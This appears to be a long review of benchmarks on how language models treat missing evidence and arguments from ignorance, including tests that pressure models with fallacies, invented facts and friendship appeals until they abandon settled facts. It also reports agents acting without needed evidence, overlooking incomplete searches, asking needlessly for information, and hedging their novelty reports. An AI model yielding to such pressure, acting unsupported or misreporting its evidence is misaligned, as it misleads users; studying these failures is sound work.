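MAFALDA includes 63 texts without a fallacy, but its design does not ensure that any of them contain a good argument from missing evidence. Helwe and colleagues also define a fallacy as an argument whose premises "do not entail the conclusion", meaning that the premises could be true and the conclusion false. By this standard, even the argument from the good drug test in the previous section is a fallacy, as is almost every other inference from a sample or an experiment.

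People also find it hard to agree on labels. Helwe and colleagues asked four people to label 20 of their 200 texts and tested GPT-3.5 on all 200. When the task was only to find the fallacious passages, the people's F1 scores averaged 0.749 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.627. When the task also required naming the exact type of fallacy, the people averaged 0.186 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.138, even though Helwe and colleagues accepted several labels for a passage where more than one was defensible. A model's low score at naming fallacies can therefore come from unclear categories as well as from poor reasoning.

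*Reason from Fallacy* includes a task in which the model gets a premise and two possible conclusions, and has to choose the conclusion that would produce a particular fallacy. This is harder to pass by spotting phrases, because the model has to consider how the premise and conclusion fit together. But the task doesn't test whether the model avoids fallacious conclusions when nobody has mentioned fallacies.

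### Arguments aimed at the model

A persuasion test checks whether an argument changes the model's answer to a question, rather than asking the model for its opinion of the argument. *Truth or Sophistry?* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) introduces LoFa, a benchmark of this kind with 1,952 factual questions and about ten fallacious arguments for each.

One question is which element is most abundant in the Earth's crust. The test first asks the model this question and continues only if it gives the right answer, oxygen. It then presents the false claim that the answer is not oxygen, without any argument, and stops if the model accepts it. Finally, it gives the model up to three arguments for the false claim, all using the same type of fallacy, and repeats the question after each one. One hasty generalisation, for example, is that silicon dominates the whole crust because the sand of the Sahara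 is rich in silicon.

A model counts as resisting if it has not switched to the wrong answer after the third argument. Its score is the share of cases in which it resists, counting only those that got past the first two steps. The average scores over four sets of questions and ten fallacies were roughly as follows.

| Model | Year of release | Average resistance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2023 | 66% |
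| GPT-4 | 2023 | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2024 | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 77% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 89% |

The newest of these models is now two years old, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. Larger Llama models resisted the fallacies better than smaller ones. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its resistance to most of the fallacies by 7 to 13 points on one set of questions, although its resistance to appeals to authority fell slightly. On ArgBench, by contrast, the same instruction lowered GPT-4.1's score. Step-by-step reasoning may help a model stick to a fact it knows even if it doesn't help the model classify arguments.

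The argument from ignorance is not among the ten fallacies, and the averages are a poor guide to how the models would have handled it, because resistance can vary widely between fallacies. Llama 3.1 405B resisted circular reasoning 93% of the time but resisted equivocation, which changes the meaning of a word partway through an argument, only 29% of the time.

It is also unclear how much of the persuasion came from the fallacies. To help write the arguments, Shen and colleagues had another model invent supporting "facts", such as a study by a fictitious geological society that found the crust to be 55.4% silicon. In the published example, an appeal to authority quotes a made-up geologist who gives a similar figure. A model that changes its answer may have accepted the invented evidence, which is a different mistake from following bad logic. The second step doesn't rule this out, because the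 bare claim comes without invented evidence. A better comparison would present the same invented facts without the fallacy.

The first two steps also mean that each model's score covers a different set of cases. When a model accepts a bare claim, the test drops that case before the arguments begin, so the score covers only the answers the model held more firmly. This could make a model that readily accepts bare claims look more resistant than it is.

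Adding the argument from ignorance to LoFa would not be enough to test how a model handles open questions, because every question in LoFa has a known answer. "Nobody has disproved that silicon is the most abundant element" is false, since geologists have measured the crust. A model could reject the argument by remembering the measurements, without noticing that the inference is flawed. The fallacy is a harder test when the premise is true, as it was for the polynomial Hirsch conjecture until November 2026. The model then has no disproof to remember, so it has to recognise that the lack of one doesn't establish the claim.

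In LOGICOM, an earlier test by Payandeh and colleagues, one model argued for a position, another defended the opposite side and a third moderated. Shen and colleagues report that the defending models often changed their stance in response to fallacious arguments. Shen and colleagues object that topics such as "Should the School Day Be Longer?" have no correct answer, so a change of stance can't be counted as an error.

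The objection is fair for that topic, where people can agree on the evidence and still disagree about what matters, but it doesn't apply to all questions without a known answer. In September 2026, "open" was the correct answer for the Hirsch conjecture, and a model persuaded by an argument to switch from "open" to "true" would have made an identifiable mistake. A persuasion test can therefore use open questions and still have correct answers, as long as it counts "open" as correct where it applies.

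### Talking a model out of a settled fact

A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat a settled question as open. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tried to induce this mistake on five well-established claims: that the Earth is not flat, that two and two make four, that evolution is true, that the Apollo landings happened and that Barcelona is not the capital of Spain. They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors in February 2026.

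Each conversation began with the false statement, which the model rejected. The challenger then pressed the model with up to 20 moves. Some attacked the model's right to claim any knowledge, with lines such as "You do not know that BELIEF is true", where BELIEF stands for the model's claim. They also said that the model was only repeating its training data. Others appealed to friendship and trust, used the model's earlier concessions against it or criticised how it argued. None offered evidence against the model's claim.

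Sokol and colleagues got every model they tested to give in. Appeals to friendship were enough for the older models, which typically gave in within three to eight turns. Some newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted those appeals and gave in only after longer arguments about what a language model can know and how the model was defending itself.

Sokol and colleagues showed that a model can give in, but not how often this happens. They ran each conversation five times, counted a model as giving in if it did so even once, and changed their approach when it resisted. A user who isn't trying to make the model give in might never see it do so.

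The study counts a model as giving in if it either accepts the false statement or suspends judgment about the true one, and the published results don't separate the two. A model that concludes the Earth is flat because it can't prove otherwise commits something close to the negative form of the argument from ignorance, while one that concludes the question is undecided because it can't verify the Earth's shape treats a settled question as open. Some models also accepted the false claim after the challenger asked to be trusted, which needn't involve any inference from missing proof.

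The results are more informative about the argument Locke described, in which one person demands that another accept a claim or produce a better case. Sokol and colleagues observed that models kept their position while they had a rebuttal and withdrew it when they had none left.

Sokol and colleagues add that, when the models gave in, none of them took the sensible course of admitting that they had no answer while keeping the belief. This is less revealing than it sounds, because a model that did this would not have counted as giving in. The study doesn't report how often models did this across all the conversations, which would be more useful to know.

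LoFa counts a model as having resisted if it moves from "oxygen" to "I'm not sure", whereas Sokol and colleagues count a model as having given in if it moves from "the Earth is round" to "I can't say". Sokol and colleagues' stricter rule makes more sense for settled questions, since the evidence hasn't changed and the model has lost a correct answer. For an open question, "I'm not sure" may be the right answer.

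### A user who says "you can't disprove it"

No published persuasion test appears to use the positive form of the argument on an open question. The closest match is *Beyond Linear Steering* (2025), in which the model makes the argument instead of being given it. The paper presents a way to control a model's style by altering its internal activity as it writes. For one style, "burden of proof shift", the instructions suggest phrases such as "There's no evidence that disproves..." and tell the model to treat its own claims as true until someone disproves them. In one example, the model argues that the American healthcare system is fundamentally flawed and says it will "challenge my opponent to disprove this".

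So models can already write such arguments on request, and a tester could try them on another model with a procedure like LoFa's. The questions would have to be open at a stated date, and the test would begin with cases in which the model answers that the question is open. In one version, the user would only insist that the claim is true, and in another the user would add that nobody has disproved it. If 10% of the answers changed to "true" in the first version and 25% in the second, the argument would account for the extra 15 percentage points. Repeating the test with "nobody has proved it, so it is false" would cover the negative form.

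The test would also need cases in which the model should change its answer. For example, a user might truthfully report that a thorough search found no counterexample, when the search would very probably have found one if one existed. Without these cases, a model that answers "open" to everything would get a perfect score even though it ignores good evidence.

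## Experiments that change only what the evidence leaves out

Two benchmarks from 2026, CROWN-QA and ClosureBench, match cases where missing evidence justifies a definite answer with cases where it doesn't. The question and the visible facts stay the same, and only the completeness of the record changes. The model should answer "no" if the record is complete and "unknown" if it isn't.

Both benchmarks test only the negative form of the argument from ignorance. Items for the positive form would need a record of refutations, like the inbox of refusals in the staff picnic example.

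A model can err by over-closure, answering "no" when the record is too incomplete to justify it, or by under-closure, answering "unknown" when the record is complete enough to justify "no".

### A master index and a highlights digest

Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, built CROWN-QA mostly from invented records. In one item, the model must say whether a fictional conference, MLConf 2025, published a paper with "structured prompt plans" in its title. It is given three titles, none of which contains the phrase. In one version the titles come from the "master index" of the proceedings, so the correct answer is "no". In the other they come from a "highlights digest", which would leave out many papers, so the correct answer is "unknown".

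CROWN-QA has 2,500 matched pairs like this one, on student records, grant eligibility, medical contraindications, legal rules and catalogues. In half of them, the incomplete version is a partial record such as the digest. In the other half, the record is complete but covers less than the question does. For example, the question may be about every track of a conference, while the record is a complete index of only the main track. The answer is "unknown", because the paper could be in another track. Models that answer "no" whenever the text contains a word like "complete" get these scope mismatches wrong.

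The model has to choose between the labels "certified negative" and "unknown". Scoring each choice separately can make a model look better than it is. With a plain prompt, Gemma-4-12B was right about 99.1% of the complete records but only 24.0% of the incomplete ones, mostly because it nearly always answered "certified negative". Its average was still 61.5%. Min and colleagues therefore also measured how often a model labeled both the complete and incomplete versions of a record correctly. Gemma did so for 23.2% of pairs, slightly below the 25% expected from random guessing.

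With the plain prompt, the over-closure rates were 37.2% for Qwen3.5-9B, 40.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 76.0% for Gemma. The under-closure rates were 21.6%, 11.8% and 0.9%, so all three models leaned towards "no". But the plain prompt didn't explain the labels, so a model could have taken "certified negative" to mean only that the phrase wasn't in the list. When the prompt stated the rule, over-closure fell to 26.9%, 13.3% and 44.6%. Some of the original errors may have come from misreading the task.

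Partial records caused more errors than scope mismatches. With the plain prompt, Haiku got both versions right in 69.0% of the scope-mismatch pairs but only 26.1% of the partial-record pairs. How an item conveyed completeness mattered even more. The table gives the percentage of partial-record pairs in which each model got both versions right when the prompt stated the rule and asked for step-by-step reasoning.

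| How the item conveys completeness | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States it outright ("this is the complete list") | 94.9 | 100.0 | 99.4 |
| Paraphrases it ("the official registry of all...") | 97.1 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| Implies it by the type of source | 8.7 | 15.1 | 6.4 |
| Adds a distracting mention of a complete source | 33.3 | 75.6 | 61.5 |

The models applied the rule almost perfectly when they were told whether the record was complete, but not when they had to infer this from the type of source. In the four main prompting conditions, they correctly answered "unknown" for at most 27.9% of the implicitly partial records, but correctly answered "no" for at least 82.4% of the implicitly complete ones.

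The answer key for these items is open to some doubt. It comes from the design of the items, not from people's judgments, and stating that the master index lists three titles doesn't quite rule out that it lists more. But a reader that strict would answer "unknown" to both versions, whereas the models usually answered "no" to both. The partial sources also included an "activity feed" and a "briefing summary", which few people would expect to list everything.

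### Prompts that trade one error for the other

Min and colleagues tried several ways to fix these errors. In one prompt, they told the model to answer "unknown" if it was unsure, and in another they had it review its first answer. In a "certificate" prompt, they asked it to write down what the question covers, what the evidence covers and whether the evidence is complete for the question. Each cell below gives the over-closure rate, then the under-closure rate, in percent.

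| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 37.2 / 21.6 | 40.8 / 11.8 | 76.0 / 0.9 |
| Rule | 26.9 / 13.2 | 13.3 / 19.6 | 44.6 / 5.4 |
| Rule, reasoning step by step | 27.9 / 4.4 | 12.4 / 7.8 | 24.8 / 4.9 |
| Rule, "unknown" if unsure | 13.0 / 30.6 | 12.1 / 21.7 | 31.0 / 6.8 |
| Rule, then a review | 8.8 / 42.3 | 16.6 / 13.1 | 51.8 / 2.0 |
| Certificate | 20.4 / 14.0 | 13.3 / 11.0 | 55.6 / 1.9 |

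Telling Qwen to answer "unknown" if unsure halved its over-closure but more than doubled its under-closure. Having the models review their first answers pushed Qwen further towards "unknown" but pushed Gemma towards "no". Min and colleagues conclude that prompting redistributes errors instead of removing them. That is a little too pessimistic, since the rule with step-by-step reasoning gave Qwen and Haiku fewer errors of both kinds than the plain prompt did. On implicitly partial records, however, adding step-by-step reasoning to the rule lowered Qwen's accuracy by 3.8 percentage points and Haiku's by 5.8.

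The certificates suggest that errors often start in the description of what the evidence covered. That description contained the first mistake in 50.1% of Qwen's certificates that led to a wrong answer, 45.4% of Haiku's and 72.0% of Gemma's. A model that mistakes a digest for a full index and then answers "no" has reasoned correctly from a false premise, which is different from ignoring whether the record is complete. Over-closure rates count both errors, so they are an upper limit on how often these models argued from ignorance. The certificates can't reliably separate the two either, because what a model writes about its evidence may not be what determined its answer.

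### Real proceedings and drug labels

CROWN-QA also has 533 sets of items based on real documents. About half use lists of titles from the ACL Anthology, an archive of research papers on language processing, and the rest use American drug labels. Each set has three versions of the evidence: one that is complete, one that is complete but too narrow in scope, and one that is partial. For example, one question asks whether the warnings section of a label for atropine contains the phrase "Impaired Renal Function". The model sees either the whole section, only the subsection on blood pressure, or the label's highlights, which include a notice that they are incomplete.

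With the paper titles, the same prompt could produce opposite errors in different models. When the prompt stated the rule, Qwen answered "unknown" every time, even for the complete lists. Gemma answered "no" to almost everything, getting 99.6% of the complete lists right and none of the others. Haiku got 99.2% of the complete lists right but only 3.0% of the partial ones. No combination of model and prompt did better on partial lists than on lists whose scope was too narrow, which matches the result for the invented records.

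The drug labels were easier. With the rule and step-by-step reasoning, every model got at least 94.8% of the complete sections right, all of the narrower subsections, and at least 85.0% of the highlights. The highlights carry an explicit notice that they are incomplete, so this is consistent with the results for invented records. But the real documents give less control than the matched pairs, because both the displayed text and its coverage differ between versions.

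### Three rules for one missing approval

*ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) tells the model which information is complete, so the model doesn't have to guess. In one scenario, a service may deploy to production if it has passed its unit tests and has deployment approval. Service F has passed its unit tests, but nothing indicates whether it has approval. The model has to say whether "Service F may deploy to production" is true, false or unknown.

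The answer depends on which of three rules the prompt gives for missing facts. It is "unknown" under the open-world assumption and "false" under the closed-world assumption. Under the third rule, local closure, the prompt lists the types of fact for which its information is complete. In this scenario the list includes both approval and permission to deploy, so the answer is again "false".

If the list had included approval but not permission to deploy, the answer would have been "unknown". Service F would count as lacking approval, but the scenario gives only one way to get permission and doesn't rule out others. The model therefore has to check whether the list covers the claim in question, not just something relevant to it.

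ClosureBench has 320 scenarios in eight areas, including hospital access, finance and robotics. Each appears under all three rules, which makes 960 items. In 192 scenarios the answer changes with the rule. The other 128 are controls, where the stated facts settle the answer under all three rules. A program that always treated missing facts the same way would score 70% overall but would never get all three versions of a changing scenario right.

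The table gives the percentage of correct answers by six models. The last column covers items where local closure makes the claim false.

| Model | All items | Changing scenarios, all three versions right | Claims that local closure makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 71.18 | 18.23 | 4.51 |
| Mistral Small | 80.38 | 27.60 | 31.60 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.31 | 68.75 | 49.65 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.61 | 77.43 | 62.15 |
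| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 95.59 | 78.47 | 56.95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.86 | 99.31 | 99.65 |

Mistral Medium scored nearly perfectly in the first column but missed over two-fifths of the claims that local closure makes false. Like the two DeepSeek models, it got every item right where local closure left the claim open, so it erred by answering "unknown" too often. Llama 4 Maverick's scores show that the items are clear enough for a model to solve.

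ClosureBench's prompt asks for an answer and then a rationale, so a model that complies commits to an answer before it writes out any reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning greatly reduced under-closure for Qwen and Haiku in CROWN-QA, so ClosureBench may underestimate what its models could do if they reasoned first. Its text also comes from templates, and Belardinelli and colleagues caution that it measures whether models follow stated rules, not how they reason about ordinary records.

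### When the answer decides an action

Belardinelli and colleagues also had the models choose whether to approve a request, deny it or ask for more information in the same scenarios. When the rule for missing facts justified a denial, Llama 4 Scout asked for more information 45.60% of the time and Mistral Small 39.00%. The DeepSeek models and Mistral Medium did so 21% to 23% of the time, and Llama 4 Maverick never did. Someone using a system that asks unnecessarily would search for an answer that the record already contained.

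Another test split the evidence between two sources, one complete for certain types of fact and the other only partial. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrongly treated a fact's absence from the partial source as a "no" 29.70% of the time, while Mistral Small failed to treat absence from the complete source as a "no" 77.04% of the time.

A set of 100 conversations tested whether models could keep track of which types of fact had complete information. At first the information was complete for no type, then for every type, and finally for only some. All six models changed their answer at least 99% of the time when they should have. But in half of the conversations, the information was still complete for the claim's type at the end, so "false" remained correct. Llama 4 Scout wrongly went back to "unknown" in 97.33% of these conversations, Mistral Medium in 33.33% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 4.00%.

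The models in these tests only named an action. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) let AI agents carry out actions in simulated workplaces and found a more dangerous error, in which agents acted without the evidence they needed. For instance, an agent might have to confirm that a charge is a duplicate before refunding it. In 43 tasks, the researchers made one decisive record unavailable and changed nothing else. Agents based on DeepSeek V4 Flash, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Flash still acted in 46.5% to 53.5% of the runs they completed. Warning them that missing evidence doesn't imply safety had no clear effect.

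This experiment measures unsupported action, which an agent can take without inferring anything from the missing record. An agent that inferred the refund was in order because nothing showed otherwise would be using the positive form of the argument, but we can't tell from its actions alone whether it made that inference.

### Why the two benchmarks seem to disagree

Several models in ClosureBench answered "unknown" even after being told that the relevant information was complete. The models in CROWN-QA often answered "no" based on a digest. Since the two benchmarks had no models in common, the difference could come from the models, the wording or the task. A direct test would give the same models the deployment scenario twice, once with a list of which types of fact were complete and once with the approvals taken from a "master register" or a "weekly digest". Neither study ran this test,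 but other experiments provide some of the missing comparisons.

Differences between models clearly account for part of the variation in errors. Qwen and Gemma made opposite errors on the same paper titles with the same prompt, and two Llama 4 models had the best and worst scores on ClosureBench. Stronger models may also make few errors when a prompt states the rule. *Not What You Meant* (Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues, 2026) tested this with sets of rules whose answer depends on how one reads "not". For example, suppose that the alarm is on if the backup is not on, and the backup is on if the alarm is not on. The answer to "Is the alarm on?" is "yes" if the alarm only has to be on in one consistent arrangement, "no" if it must be on in all of them, and "undefined" on another standard reading.

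When the prompt named the reading, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol made no errors on the main set of 120 rule sets. Three open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters scored between 31% and 74%, depending on the model and the reading. ClosureBench tested none of the strongest current models, and these results make it doubtful that its errors would persist in them. The results are weaker evidence about CROWN-QA's digests, because the models didn't have to infer which rule applied.

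Qi, Xu and Li (2026), in *When Corrective Hints Hurt*, found that even a strong model, GPT-5.4, often answered "unknown" when the evidence implied "no". In a typical question, a customer has spent 500, can have only one spending total, and would need more than 1,000 to be a VIP, so the customer is not a VIP. GPT-5.4 got 101 of 180 such questions wrong, and in 99 of those it answered "unknown" instead of "no". Three other models didn't show this pattern on a smaller set of questions.

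In the same study, Qi and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 up to three chances to correct each wrong answer. Its accuracy rose from 43.9% to 97.8% when they told it that the correct answer was "no", but only to 67.2% when they also reminded it that missing facts are not negations. The reminder was true but irrelevant, since the "no" followed from the stated facts, and it seems to have drawn the model back to "unknown". ClosureBench's prompts contain similar wording. Under local closure, for example, they state that some missing facts are unknown, which may have made models more cautious about the facts that statement didn't apply to.

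Even strong models tend to overlook a limit that the text doesn't mention. Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, gave Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro results from a search tool for a historical archive. In one case, 4,772 documents matched, but the tool returned 20 and reported "Found 20 document(s)". In 62% of answers to questions of this type, the models made unsupported claims about the archive as a whole. The rate fell to zero when the text said that the list was partial.

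Another tool searched only the first million characters of a document, and describing this limit more clearly reduced unsupported claims from 100% to 8%. The original text had misled the models by saying that the tool had searched everything. Some of the clearer texts also gave instructions for handling the limit, so Jeffries can't attribute the whole improvement to disclosing it.

The disagreement is also smaller than it looks because the tasks differ. In ClosureBench's conversations, the models nearly always switched to "false" once everything was complete, so they could infer a "no" from a complete record. Most of their errors came when the prompt said that only some types of fact were complete, and they often failed to work out whether the claim was covered. In CROWN-QA, the prompt didn't state the limit, so the models had to infer it from what they knew about digests and feeds.

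These results suggest that models respond to mentions of incompleteness more than to incompleteness itself. They become too cautious when a mention doesn't apply to the question and too confident when a real gap goes unmentioned. This can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma kept answering "no" after the prompt explained incompleteness.

Unmentioned gaps in evidence are common in practice. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) notes that many tools return a first page of results without indicating what they left out. As one remedy, *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) recommends that, before the model sees a result, developers distinguish a search that found nothing from a search that failed, and decide from each source's coverage whether finding nothing counts as a "no".

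That remedy covers only gaps that developers can foresee, but an agent can also create a gap by stopping its search early. In *MExAS*, Zhang, Roth and Wolfson (2026) asked agents to find every relevant document in collections of thousands. Agents based on GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra found on average 62.8% and 69.6% of the relevant documents, respectively. They rarely acknowledged that their results might be incomplete, even when they had reviewed less than half of the collection.

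## Tests on scientific claims and open research questions

Scientific papers rarely list what they leave out, so a model that reads them has to judge whether an omission means anything. Researchers test this either by giving a model a claim and some evidence and asking it to choose a label, or by asking for a free-form answer about what is known on a question. Recent models are fairly good at choosing labels but often don't state the same judgment clearly in free-form answers.

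### Supported, contradicted or not enough evidence

Claim verification is the task of deciding whether a text supports a claim, contradicts it or does neither. Much of the work uses SciFact, which pairs claims with the abstracts of scientific papers, or CliniFact, which does the same for claims from clinical research. In PubMedQA, another common benchmark, the task is to answer questions with "yes", "no" or "maybe" based on an abstract.

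If the text neither supports nor contradicts a claim, the correct label is "not enough evidence". A model that answers "contradicted" may be using the negative form of the argument from ignorance. A model that answers "supported" has accepted an unsupported claim. This is the positive form only if the model accepted the claim because nothing in the text refuted it, which the label alone can't show.

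*An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar, 2026) combined 448 claims from SciFact with 1,587 from CliniFact. For each claim, the researchers retrieved the five most relevant sentences from its source and gave them to four models. Three were language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The fourth was a much smaller inference model, which only estimates how likely one sentence is to support, contradict or be neutral towards another.

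The small model mislabelled 978 of the 1,025 claims whose correct label was "not enough evidence", marking 447 as "support" and 531 as "contradict". In 61.5% of these errors, however, "neutral" had more than 90% of the weighted probability. Much of the fault lay in the rule for turning probabilities into a label, which compared only support with contradiction and ignored the neutral share.

In one case, "neutral" had 97% of the probability, support about 1.65% and contradiction about 1.35%, so support's share of the non-neutral probability was 0.551. The rule labelled a claim "support" if this share was at least 0.52, "contradict" if it was at most 0.48, and "not enough evidence" only if it fell between the two. Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues had left out the neutral share so that one relevant sentence could outweigh four irrelevant ones. They chose the threshold using only claims that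 were supported or contradicted, so that stage did not penalise a rule that almost never answers "not enough evidence".

The three language models read the same sentences and labelled 80% to 96% of the missing-evidence claims correctly. Most of each model's errors on these claims were answers of "support" (179 for Mistral 7B, 65 for Llama 3.1 8B and 35 for Qwen3 8B), so there is little sign of the negative form. Qwen and Llama made more errors by being too cautious, answering "not enough evidence" for 289 and 206 of the 858 supported claims, respectively.

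Some of that caution may have been correct. In a separate set of SciFact claims, the five retrieved sentences contained none of the annotated evidence about 6% of the time. The benchmark could also make the models look better than they are. All its "not enough evidence" claims come from CliniFact and all its contradicted claims from SciFact, so differences between the two collections may have helped the models distinguish the two kinds of claim.

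Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues also tried keeping a definite label only when the small model and a language model agreed, and otherwise answering "not enough evidence". For Qwen, this corrected 11 wrong answers and overturned 133 right ones. This rule is cautious, but when two models disagree, one of them may still have had enough evidence for a definite label.

CliniFact has another 383 claims labeled "inconclusive", which the study left out because its system could not give that answer. Such claims could help test whether models make the common mistake of taking a statistically non-significant result in a clinical trial as proof that a treatment has no effect. A small trial's failure to find a benefit is only weak evidence that there is none, as with the less sensitive drug test.

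Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, also relied on a small inference model. A language model broke each claim into conditions, and the inference model checked them against the evidence. On SciFact, the system was right about 40% of the time with each of the six language models they tested. Its errors seem to have been definite verdicts on claims that the evidence neither supported nor refuted. When the researchers switched off the evidence check, the system always gave its noncommittal answer and its accuracy rose to 100%, which could only happen if the right label for every claim they scored was "not enough evidence".

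Abdaljalil and colleagues conclude that knowing when to abstain matters more than the choice of model. Their design only weakly supports the claim that model choice matters less, because the same inference model supplied the judgments behind every verdict. Differences in how well the language models judge evidence would therefore hardly have shown up.

### Claims with one false part

A scientific claim often asserts several things, and a model may check only the most prominent one. Existing benchmarks seldom reveal this because their false claims usually have an obvious fault, such as a changed number. For *When Verification Fails*, Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) wrote claims in which the most prominent part agrees with the evidence but a less prominent part conflicts with it. Noticing the conflict often requires combining two sentences of a clinical report, two columns of a table or two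 trends in a chart.

All eight commercial models in the study rejected fewer of these claims than of ordinary false claims. The table shows the percentage of ordinary false claims that each of three models rejected, followed by the percentage of the new claims.

| Model | Clinical trials | Tables | Charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.1 / 88.7 | 93.0 / 91.0 | 92.5 / 87.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.6 / 86.2 | 92.5 / 89.5 | 94.8 / 83.1 |
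| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 86.6 / 73.9 | 89.0 / 74.0 | 87.3 / 60.6 |

Claude accepted only 52.6% of the true claims about charts, so its drops may be smaller than Gemini's because it rejected more claims, true or false, rather than because it reasoned better.

The evidence contradicts the false parts of these claims, so a model that accepts them has overlooked something and may not have argued from ignorance. But a follow-up experiment came close to testing the positive form. Liu and colleagues told Gemini 3.0 Flash either to accept a claim only if the evidence supports every part of it (a strict rule) or to accept a claim unless the evidence contradicts it (a lenient rule). The lenient rule states the positive form as an instruction. Liu and colleagues call this rule the "open-world assumption", although in logic that term normally means treating missing facts as unknown, not as true.

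Without either rule, Gemini's behaviour fell between its behaviour under the two rules. This might mean it partly accepts claims by default, but a model that tries to check every part of a claim and misses some would behave the same way. The strict rule made Gemini reject more false claims but also more true ones, and none of the prompts improved accuracy on both.

Another experiment suggests that the models' main difficulty was combining evidence. Giving them the relevant facts separately did not consistently improve their results, but they did better when the researchers also explained how the facts fitted together.

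### When silence counts as refutation

Benchmarks also differ on how to label a claim that the evidence doesn't address, so a model that often answers "refuted" for such claims can be wrong in one study and right in another.

Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, distinguished claims that Wikipedia contradicts from claims it neither supports nor contradicts. They had GPT-5-mini write about a million encyclopedia articles from memory, then had another model compare claims from a random sample with Wikipedia and label each one "supported", "refuted" or "insufficient". Where Wikipedia covered the subject, the second model labelled 68.4% of claims supported, 1.2% refuted and 30.5% insufficient. If the only labels had been "supported" and "not supported", nearly a third of the claims would have looked like errors.

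The "refuted" labels were less reliable than the others. One person reviewed 99 claims, 33 with each label, and judged only 24 of the 99 to be refuted. Some claims labeled "refuted" may therefore have been neither supported nor contradicted.

GPT-5-mini began with an article about the engineer Vannevar Bush and followed links from each article to new subjects. One link away from Bush, Wikipedia supported 94.0% of the claims and had too little information to judge 4.0%. Six links away, where the subjects were more obscure, it supported 56.0% and had too little to judge 43.0%. Wikipedia refuted no more than 2% of the claims at any distance. Comparing GPT-5-mini with two other models on less widely shared subjects, Saeed and Razniewski write that "models remain right about what they assert" even as outside evidence can verify less of it.

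That inference is close to the positive form of the argument from ignorance. Wikipedia's article on a little-known chemist may not say where she studied, in which case it won't contradict a false claim about her university. In the Bayesian account, *s* is low for obscure subjects, so the scarcity of refutations is weak evidence that the unverified claims are true.

The benchmark in *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (Ai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has 718 claims from databases that experts maintain, for example that one protein activates another or that a certain object is a planet. A system should answer "refute" if the evidence contradicts the claim or, by design, if a thorough search finds nothing to substantiate it. It should answer "uncertain" if the evidence addresses the claim without resolving it.

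Ai and colleagues explain that "refute" means the evidence doesn't warrant accepting a claim, not that the claim is false. The label therefore places the burden of proof on the claim, which suits database maintainers deciding what to include. But someone who sees the label without the definition could easily conclude that the claim is false.

The rule only works if the system can tell a thorough search from a shallow one. On 406 claims in molecular biology, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the experts' labels 60.3% of the time when given a single reference abstract per claim, and 52.2% of the time when given five abstracts from an automatic search instead. In both cases it answered "refute" too often, which Ai and colleagues attribute to its treating a lack of support as refutation. The definition of "refute" may have encouraged this, since Claude had to decide whether a few abstracts amounted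 to a thorough search. Models made a similar mistake with the highlights digests in CROWN-QA.

A longer search helped. Ai and colleagues built a system that extracts facts from papers, records whether each supports the claim, and keeps searching until a separate program scores the record as sufficient or the search reaches a limit. Its answers matched 73% of the labels across the whole benchmark, compared with 68% for the general-purpose agents Claude Code and Codex.

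These scores count "uncertain" as wrong because the answer key contains only "support" and "refute". On 85 claims in nuclear physics, a system called OpenScholar answered "uncertain" 98% of the time and scored 2%, while random guessing scored 34%. OpenScholar failed to find what the experts knew, but "uncertain" may have fairly described the papers it did find.

### Asking whether anyone has studied a question

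A researcher planning a project will probably ask a model whether anyone has already studied the question, rather than give it a list of labels. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, compared models' ordinary answers to such questions with their judgments when limited to yes or no.

The main test used 40 questions from highly rated papers that the Conference on Language Modeling accepted in 2026. The papers appeared after the models' training, and Zyskind took the reviewers' acceptance as evidence that the questions were new. For each question, the models could search for papers from before the submission deadline, except the paper that answered it.

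Each model first received a request from a user who said they were about to start a research project and wanted to check the literature. In a fresh session, the same model received the papers it had found. It then had to answer "yes" (studied) or "no" (unstudied) and give a probability that someone had studied the question.

Two other AI models labelled the ordinary answers "studied", "open" or "hedged". A hedged answer might call the question partly studied, or call it open but say that earlier work had done most of it. The reporting gap is the percentage of questions that a model judged unstudied minus the percentage of its ordinary answers that plainly called the question open.

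| Model | Judged unstudied (%) | Plainly called open (%) | Reporting gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98 | 8 | 90 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100 | 38 | 62 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92 | 35 | 57 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98 | 68 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78 | 48 | 30 |

One question was whether a language model can use a handful of someone's past decisions to predict what personal information they will share. GPT-6 Sol's ordinary answer was "Yes—substantially, though your exact setting may still be open." When it had to choose between yes and no, it answered "no" and gave a 30% probability that an earlier study existed.

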